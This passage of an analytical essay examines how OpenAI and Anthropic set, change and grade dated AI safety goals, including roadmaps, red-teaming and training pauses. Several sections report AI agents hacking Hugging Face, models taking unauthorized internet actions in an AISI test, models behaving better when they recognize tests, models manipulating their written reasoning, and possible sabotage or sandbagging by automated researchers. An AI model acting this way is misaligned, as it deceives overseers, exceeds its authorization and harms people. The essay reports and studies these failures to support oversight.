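| Completes half of a set of checkable tasks of a few days | METR, November 2026 | Met |
| Completes half of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour tasks without help | 35% in October 2026 | Not met |
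| Produces research work that an employer would accept without revision | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Not met |

OpenAI could reasonably have chosen any of the first three in October 2025. People would then have learned much more from its September announcement.

OpenAI could also have asked an outside group to judge whether it had met its goal. Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, and METR published its conclusions in November 2026. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still tell readers where Anthropic had removed information. Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgment, but METR was not assessing its own goal, as OpenAI was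 in its September report.

### The 2028 goal and the hopes for alignment

OpenAI's deadline for building its automated AI researcher is March 2028, but it has said little about how it will judge whether it has succeeded. Heaven reports that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center," made up of many agents that can work indefinitely. Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI describes only a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. None of these descriptions includes a list of tasks, a success rate or an outside grader.

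Choosing questions would be a large step up from the intern's work. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote for researchers in August. METR also found this sort of work the hardest to measure, so OpenAI may struggle to write a good test for it. It could still publish a rough one now, more than a year before the deadline, and improve it in public.

In 2023 OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving alignment, and wanted to build an automated researcher to do it. By 2026 it had set dates for the automated researcher instead, and alignment had become one of the problems that researcher might work on. OpenAI said it was pursuing automated research "in part" because this could help solve alignment, but it set no date for doing so.

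In a September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defenses against dangerous AI. Kahn called this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. But Pachocki also wrote in the essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

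The charge of circularity understates the case for relying on automated research. Much alignment work is ordinary engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for bugs, and agents already speed up this kind of work. If a model can do it safely under supervision, alignment researchers could try many more ideas, even if people still had to choose them.

The harder problem is telling good alignment research from bad. People can check an agent's fix to a program by running the program, but when an agent reports that a new method makes models honest, a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's could pass for a discovery, and that might even serve a misaligned agent's goals. The 2023 plan was to test the automated researcher before anyone relied on it. One way to test it might be to read its written reasoning to see what it is doing, but Pachocki wrote that laboratories can rely less and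 less on this method.

An automated researcher that is good at alignment would also be good at making models more capable, so OpenAI's leaders would have to decide how to divide its time between the two. In 2023 and 2024, Superalignment's human researchers competed with capabilities work for compute and lost. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI did not say what share of an automated researcher's work, or of the compute to run it, would go to alignment.

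## Anthropic's dated safety goals and how each was closed

Outsiders can follow Anthropic's dated safety goals much more easily than OpenAI's, because the Frontier Safety Roadmap comes with an archive of closed goals in their original wording and a dated log of changes. Readers can see that Anthropic finished one research goal early, moved the date of another, renamed a third, and retired its only alignment goal 18 days after it was due.

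### How the Roadmap works

Every goal has a target date and a description of the result Anthropic wants. For four of the five goals it has closed, the company also said in advance how confident it was. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees how the company pursues its mission, see a complete version of the goals. The public version omits details that could help attackers or competitors.

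Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its dated safety goals as "not hard commitments" but goals "against which we will openly grade our progress." Much of the work depends on several departments and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities." A security engineer who needs help from a busy product team can point to a public date. The policy also requires Anthropic to discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

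Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious "because we simply can't execute." This standard rules out less than it seems to, because companies always have more work than their staff can do. A team about to miss a date can nearly always say, truthfully, that it put other work first, so it matters more what that work was. The Roadmap may be working as intended if people moved to a more urgent safety goal, but it has failed as a forcing function if they moved to a product launch.

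Anthropic believes its policy has worked as a forcing function before, and cites the ASL-3 protections, which are filters and security measures against model theft and the use of Claude for chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic prepared those protections under an older policy, which implied that it would stop development if they weren't ready. The only consequence of missing a Roadmap goal is some embarrassment for the company.

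Anthropic also used to require a comprehensive assessment of its models' dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because, according to the policy's change log, the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. Martin Marietta's engineers had the same problem with their demonstrations.

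### What the February policy gave up

Under the older versions of the policy, Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund point out that this promise was always conditional. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones, and Anthropic broadened that clause in the second version.

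Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It also turned some of the stronger future protections, including security good enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and added the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

Anthropic's main argument was that one company cannot control the overall risk. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger very burdensome measures or a pause. NASA's managers had a similar incentive when they decided how to classify the foam loss before Columbia's last flight.

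Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worried that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

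Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the old levels existed to force Anthropic either to take expensive precautions or to admit that it hadn't. He thought the new policy contained no real commitments and left outsiders to trust the company. He also wrote that its plans for when AI can automate research would help against theft, misuse and bad behavior that already exists, but not against the central danger, an AI that improves so rapidly that it outsmarts the people in charge.

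Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Even after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

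### Every goal since February 2026

The table lists the two "moonshot" security projects separately, although Anthropic treats them as later stages of one goal. Outcomes are as of late November 2026.

| Goal | Original due date | Changes | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three moonshot security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two under way by April 2 | Anthropic |
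| Isolated-network project, first phase (set in April) | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic |
| Prototype of provable inference (set in April) | September 30, 2026 | Renamed in October | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic |
| Report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal | Anthropic |
| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Declared fulfilled July 8 | Anthropic |
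| Upholding Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Publication rule reworded in July | Retired October 19 | Anthropic |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Completed October 6, 2026 | Anthropic, by comparison with outsiders' work |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Monitoring of all critical internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
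| Security improvements across the company | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open | Nobody yet |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators (set in October) | December 15, 2026 | None | Open | Nobody yet |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI (set in October) | January 15, 2027 | None | Open | Nobody yet |

Some of these goals were much easier than others. To meet two of the four it has completed, Anthropic only had to start some projects and write an internal report. In the summary of the data goal, Anthropic also promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report, but the details allowed it to announce instead that it would not set any. It did so in May, explaining that other internal processes would keep the work moving. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the report is internal and the work no longer has a public deadline.

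Anthropic can similarly meet its goal on the pace of AI by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. A goal like this still requires a decision by a set date, but the company can hardly fail to meet it.

Anthropic judged all the closed goals itself. Its policy requires an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* went further and examined the substance of part of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had come out later, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. No outsider seems to have published a comparable review of a Roadmap goal.

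### Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's automated jailbreak system had to be at least as capable as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined.

Anthropic reports that the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. The 24 results aren't independent, because the same eight questions came up three times. But even if we count only eight contests and ignore the tie, a system no better than the best humans would have only a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

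This is the best-documented success on the Roadmap. Anthropic published the test more than seven months before it announced the result, kept the test unchanged, and compared its system with the work of people it was paying to find weaknesses.

The evidence still doesn't fully match the goal. Anthropic compared its system with the best human submission on each question, which doesn't quite measure the participants' collective ability. Suppose three people each find a different moderately serious jailbreak, and the system finds only one, slightly more serious than any of theirs. The system would win the comparison, but the three people together would have exposed more holes. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial overall, but in October it published only a short summary and promised a longer post. The goal also covered filters against chemical and biological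 weapons, but the comparison used only the biological ones.

None of this suggests that Anthropic made the goal easier to meet, and the margin was so large that a stricter comparison might well have given the same result. But Anthropic removed the goal from the Roadmap without setting a dated goal for staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers.

### The isolated-network project

One of the two moonshot projects was to find out what working under extreme security would be like. Anthropic planned to simulate, on a very small scale, networks cut off from the outside world, with limited remote connections and matching physical security. The first phase, due May 15, 2026, was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

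Ten days before that date, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30. It wanted to use the people and resources to speed up its company-wide security improvements instead, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when powerful AI might already exist.

By Anthropic's own standard, this was a legitimate change. The company announced it before the deadline, kept the first phase as it was, and said it was moving resources to another safety goal. In October it expanded that goal to include the security of its computing platforms and the physical security of its datacenters. A skeptic could reply that Anthropic had set the original date only a month earlier, and that a goal it can postpone by four and a half months puts little pressure on the company.

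In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work."

The first phase required only an inventory and an analysis, so the missing controls are less serious than they look from the description of the whole project alone. Anthropic also went beyond those requirements by building prototypes and starting to use some of the controls. Still, the words "broadly" and "substantive" let the company decide which parts counted. It could have avoided this by listing what was due on September 30 and marking each item done or not done.

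The change log also made a small mistake easy to check. For almost three months, the Roadmap listed September 15 as one of the project's dates. In July, Anthropic corrected this to September 30. Anthropic had already recorded September 30 as the new deadline in its May update, so the July change was a correction, not another delay.

### From "provable inference" to "inference verification"

The other moonshot project dealt with sabotage. An attacker who broke into Anthropic's systems might secretly modify a model instead of stealing it. Anthropic therefore wanted a way to "provably" sign a model's outputs, so that anyone checking them could tell which set of weights (the numbers that training produces) had generated them. A prototype was due September 30.

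Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype and that it worked on its production systems. It had also started signing all the text that its models produce and receive internally, which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. It changed the technique's name from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it believed was necessary. Its aim had been high assurance that nobody had tampered with the text, and there were several ways to get that.

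The new name may be more accurate, and a check that runs in production is more useful than many prototypes. But "provable" was the most demanding word in the original goal. Suppose a company reruns a random 1% of its model's outputs on a trusted copy and compares the results. If an attacker has altered 500 outputs, the company has an over 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the attacker has altered a single important output, the company will miss it 99% of the time. Such a check gives high assurance against widespread tampering, but it doesn't prove where any particular output came from.

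Anthropic may be using a stronger method than this one. It said it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full," but it announced the new name together with the result and did not say separately whether the prototype met the old description. A sentence on what the system can and cannot prove would have answered that question.

### The retired alignment goal

"Upholding Claude's Constitution" was the only goal under the Roadmap's alignment heading. It was due October 1, 2026, and Anthropic retired it on October 19 in an update that reported on each of the goal's main parts. The last column of the table compares those reports with the goal as written.

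| Part of the goal | Anthropic's report | Met as written? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done | Yes, under the July wording |
| Assess models' behavior against the Constitution | Results reported for every model it assessed | Probably |
| Use interpretability to learn more than behavior alone reveals | Evidence in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models | Probably |
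| Thoroughly red-team the arguments that Claude is aligned | Done, but less extensively than intended | Partly |
| Check samples of training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution | Done at first, then no longer routinely | Partly |

Anthropic had been less sure of the parts that depended on interpretability, but by October it was using interpretability regularly. The shortfall was in the red-teaming, much of which does not need interpretability.

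In red-teaming, researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave to test whether Anthropic's usual assessment would catch the problem. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses the company's experience with such training as one argument that Claude does not have a severe, widespread, undetected problem. From this evidence alone, the company concluded only that such a problem was "somewhat unlikely." More red-teaming might have strengthened or overturned that conclusion.

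Anthropic gave a clearer reason for dropping the checks on training data. They had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later check of another sample also found nothing. It is reasonable to stop a procedure that takes people's time and duplicates other work.

But finding nothing is reassuring only if the check would have caught a real problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 training examples conflicts badly with the Constitution, and reviewers look at a random 5,000. Even if they recognize every bad example they see, there is a 61% chance that they will find none (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Anthropic did not give the size of its samples or say whether it had tested the process by planting bad examples. The process was also meant to find only egregious conflicts that Claude could detect, so it might miss any that Claude can't recognize.

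Events that summer give some reason for concern. Anthropic traced the hacking incidents partly to motivated reasoning in its models. It also disclosed in its August Risk Report that it had trained directly on misaligned behavior during a production training run, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Neither fact proves that the checks failed, since models can learn bad behavior from training data that looks harmless, and existing reviews may have caught the training problem. But given these events, Anthropic could usefully have explained what its checks could detect.

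Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals were most effective for alignment. Under the July wording, it promised only to keep the public Constitution up to date. In late November the Roadmap still had no dated goal for alignment.

Anthropic may have good reasons to wait. A badly chosen goal can draw effort away from better research, and one of the company's own procedures had just turned out to be redundant. Its scaling policy still includes systematic alignment assessments, with interpretability and red-teaming, among the measures it plans for when AI can automate research. Anthropic thinks that could happen as soon as early 2027 and still expects to have most of those measures in place by then. The plan no longer has a calendar date but is still tied to a level of capability, and Anthropic decides when its models have reached that level.

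Still, the retirement is the change that fits Anthropic's standard least well. It came after the deadline and left the company with a much smaller promise. Anthropic explained why it had stopped the data checks but not why it had done less red-teaming than planned, so it may have been unable to do that part. It did admit the shortfall and keep the original text public, which is more than the Human Brain Project's leaders did in their closing brochure. It would have been better still to record the goal as "partly met" before retiring it.

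Mowshowitz had been skeptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports but found the August one surprisingly candid, and he thanked the company for publishing alarming information it could have withheld. But he also expected AI companies to modify their risk thresholds whenever a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, and he wrote that he now took such documents seriously but no longer literally. It seems sensible to read the Roadmap the same way. Anthropic has mostly done the work it described there, but the wording of a goal in February did not always predict how the company would judge it in October.

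### Interpretability by 2027

The Roadmap has never included Amodei's 2025 goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He didn't define "reliably," "most" or "model problems." Suppose researchers plant 100 problems in test models and interpretability tools find 60. That is most of them, but the tools wouldn't be reliable if they also raised false alarms about half of all healthy models. We also couldn't learn much from that result about problems nobody had thought to plant.

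The press soon simplified the goal. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported that Anthropic meant to "reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027." This wording leaves out interpretability, so Anthropic could meet the reported goal with ordinary behavioral tests. The headline suggests a much more ambitious goal than Amodei had promised. Anthropic does not seem to have restated the goal since.

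When Amodei wrote the essay, the research was far from this point. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features, or patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean Anthropic had found about 3% or less. He also described a more encouraging experiment, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

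Anthropic now uses these interpretability tools on its commercial models. Its alignment goal required interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone," and the recent system cards suggest that it does. But this requirement is much easier to meet than detecting most problems, since a tool would meet it by finding one in twenty of the flaws that other tests miss.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of unwanted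 behavior.

Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This change probably brings the team closer to the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems in practice. It may also slow progress toward Amodei's longer-term "MRI for AI," because fewer people will be working on a full explanation of how models work.

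Much of the team's recent work has been investigating failures after the fact. Lindsey described a growing need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, and the team has helped investigate the hacking incidents. But people already knew about those incidents. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic discovered the three it reported in July through a large retrospective review, which it began after OpenAI had problems of its own. Explaining known failures is valuable, but Amodei's goal was to find problems, preferably before deployment.

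Judging whether the goal was met, either at the end of 2026 or a year later, requires knowing how many of a model's problems were found through interpretability and how many were found in other ways. Anthropic does not seem to have published these counts.

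## Where alignment differs from past missions

Alignment differs from past missions in several ways. For example, even if Anthropic published how many problems its interpretability tools had found, researchers could not say how many remained. Some differences make the older warnings about deadlines more serious, while others give laboratories options that NASA never had.

### No agreed test

Physicists at NIF disagreed about when they would reach ignition, but they agreed that a gain of 1, where fusion releases as much energy as the laser delivers, would count. Alignment researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't agree on a score that would show it will behave well everywhere else.

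Models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

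The same problem came up in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test of their hacking ability. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay of the scenario with Claude Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks, although when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test.

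Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 5% of the tasks they treat as real, and never in tasks they recognize as tests. The older version recognizes half of its tests, so researchers measure a misbehavior rate of 2.5%. The newer version recognizes 90% of its tests, so the measured rate falls fivefold to 0.5%, even though the model is no safer in real use.

Past missions rarely had to test something that could recognize the test and behave differently during it. The nearest parallel is Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognized official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI laboratories can also monitor their models in real use, but any harm they find there has already happened.

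Without a test for alignment, the older warnings about redefining the goal are more serious. The Human Brain Project's leaders could choose among several statements of their goal, and a laboratory that promises to "solve" alignment has at least as much freedom. The most encouraging precedent, the Human Genome Project, also applies less well, because it could publish a standard for finished sequence in advance thanks to biologists' knowledge of how to measure errors.

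### Models change during the program

Human DNA did not change while the genome project was reading it, but a laboratory that begins a long alignment program will have to apply the results to models that don't exist yet. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling at the 3.6-month rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured, the growth during a program is:

growth = 2^(length of the program in months ÷ 3.6)

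Over a one-year program, the length of task the best model can handle would double about 3.3 times, growing 10-fold. Over a four-year program like Superalignment, it would double about 13.3 times, growing roughly 10,000-fold. If the best model could handle a one-hour task at the start of those four years, the best model at the end could handle one that takes a person about five years of full-time work.

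These results depend heavily on the doubling time, which has been changing. Greenblatt (2025) gives the earlier rates in the table in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run rate, as of August 2025) | 3.3-fold | About 120-fold |
| 185 days (2024) | 3.9-fold | About 240-fold |
| 135 days (2025, to August) | 6.5-fold | About 1,800-fold |
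| 3.6 months, or about 110 days (November 2026) | 10-fold | About 10,000-fold |

A planner who relied on the long-run rate would have prepared for models that could handle tasks 120 times as long. At the latest rate, the program would face models that could handle tasks more than 80 times as long as those the planner had prepared for.

Even experts in these measurements have trouble forecasting them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best models would reach 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts were much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

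The 10,000-fold figure is a poor forecast of how dangerous models will become. METR's trend mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, and a model that can handle tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard to align. But the calculation shows why delays are more harmful in this field. If a safety goal slips by six months, the trend implies that the team will be working with models that can handle tasks about three times as long.

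Alignment methods can also go out of date, as ICOT's special computers did when ordinary chips improved. According to Kahn, Pachocki said one reason to rely less on models' written reasoning is that advanced models can manipulate it. He expected AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring.

This is an argument for short programs, because a one-year study of a current model is more likely to still be useful when it ends. But the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four to five years, and some alignment ideas may need that long too. Longer programs make most sense for questions likely to apply to many generations of models, such as how to check work that people can't judge.

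### Laboratories create some of their own urgency

AI laboratories set dates for alignment because they expect dangerous capabilities to arrive soon, and they are building those capabilities themselves. The car partnership had a weaker version of this problem because one of its members, the Environmental Protection Agency, was writing the emission rules that threatened the partnership's diesel engine.

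Laboratories have an option that most past missions lacked. Kennedy's engineers could meet their date only by working faster or simplifying the job. A laboratory that is behind on alignment can also delay its next model, which gives it more time to get the alignment results.

A laboratory may be reluctant to do this because it could lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry toward safer practices, but acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, and wrote that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic encourages competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that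 a company in second place can also set a good example. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks the effect is weaker.

One laboratory has limited influence on the overall pace of AI development. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops for six months. Its competitors reach the same point after two months, so the pause delays the world's most advanced models by only about two months, unless the competitors slow down too. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

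The pressure to declare a safety goal met is probably greater than the older missions suggest. NASA could lose money and prestige if it missed its date. An AI laboratory that admits it has missed a safety goal may also have to hold back its next model while competitors keep going.

### When AI does the research

AI is already speeding up the research that produces new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

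If AI progress doubles in speed, a laboratory that thought it had three years to solve a problem has only 18 months. Alignment research would also have to double in speed for the laboratory to be no worse off.

Before he led Superalignment, Jan Leike made the case for automated alignment research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that people need a model aligned well enough to help align the next one, and don't have to align every future system themselves. He also thought that people could check the model's work, because evaluating research is usually easier than producing it. Reviewing a paper, for example, takes much less time than writing one.

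The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thought the approach had a real chance, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) he paid more attention to how it could fail. He was more optimistic about experimental research, where people can often test a result, than about conceptual research, such as judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. Researchers have no settled way to grade conceptual work. A model with hidden aims could also sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith hoped automated experiments would help with these problems, but worried that developers might not leave enough time.

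Leike and Carlsmith agree on much of this, but their main disagreement is over how much of alignment is easy to check. METR's recent tests give some support to Carlsmith's worry. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task somewhat like conceptual alignment research. Laboratories have improved their models most in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers during training. Training a model to choose a new research direction is harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

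This limits how much automation can shorten a schedule. Suppose 70% of a four-year program is checkable work and AI makes it ten times faster, while people still do the remaining 30% at the old speed. The program now takes about 18 months:

4 years × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.5 years

Even if AI did the checkable part instantly, the program would take more than 14 months. In practice it might take longer, because people would have many more results to review.

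The genome project also relied on machines, which read most of the DNA. But laboratories could measure the machines' error rates, and the results had no bearing on the machines themselves. An automated alignment researcher may be working on methods for controlling models like itself. Kahn reported that OpenAI, which says it has already built its automated research intern, acknowledged in September that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI." RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI models developing their own successors with little human help.

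Automation may let a laboratory finish the experimental parts of a program much sooner than one would expect from the older missions. It would be risky to apply the same speedup to the final judgment of whether the results are good enough to rely on.

### Pauses of fixed length

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to use dates in another way, by announcing how long they would hold back some of their work. They can do this because they control their own pace. The pauses also give safety teams a deadline, because the paused work may resume when the time is up.

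On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

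Others think the delay will have little effect on the pace of AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the group's model shows dangerous capabilities arriving a median of only two to three days later. The effect is small partly because Anthropic is continuing its other research during the delay. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

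The pause could still be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule, because its main purpose was to give Anthropic six weeks to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. But outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is harder to explain by a gap between runs.

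Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, a shorter wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. For 14 days, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a similar wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI).

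| Measure | Lifland's estimated delay | Gould and Bostock's estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait, or 60–90 days in Lifland's analysis | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | 126 days |

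The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model. If six more models each waited 14 days and research stopped completely during every wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

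Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near a cliff. Lifland was more positive because he thought even a short wait would give the company practice with a technique it could later extend, although he believes making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown.

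OpenAI's pause came earlier, in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that improves a model's reasoning, for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer.

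A laboratory that pauses one training run can still use its chips for other work. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behavior, and it "shifted resources towards safety," according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after it announced the pause. To judge how much a pause slowed a laboratory down, outsiders would need to know how it used the freed compute.

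### Ending on a date or on a condition

A fixed date is useful mainly because people can easily check whether a laboratory kept to it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), for example, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version internally only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take a long time to appear. The auditor could enforce the wait without deciding whether the model was safe.

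A fixed pause can end before anyone has solved the problem. Suppose a security flaw is equally likely to take 4, 8 or 16 weeks to fix. A six-week pause would be long enough only one time in three, and then it would last two weeks longer than needed. A pause that continues until the flaw is fixed would average a little over nine weeks, but somebody would have to decide when the fix is good enough.

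This judgment is manageable for some security flaws but much harder for alignment, because researchers have no agreed test. The hold on OpenAI's largest run had no announced end date. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) quoted critics who asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had finished its security improvements and red-teaming. Some suspected that labs might start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

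Anthropic's delay combines the two approaches. It will last "at least" six weeks, and the company can extend it if its alignment and security are still not good enough. But Amodei did not say how Anthropic would measure this when he announced the delay, and the company currently has no dated alignment goal to use as the test. If it starts training in January, outsiders will know that the minimum wait is over but not whether the models met the higher standard.

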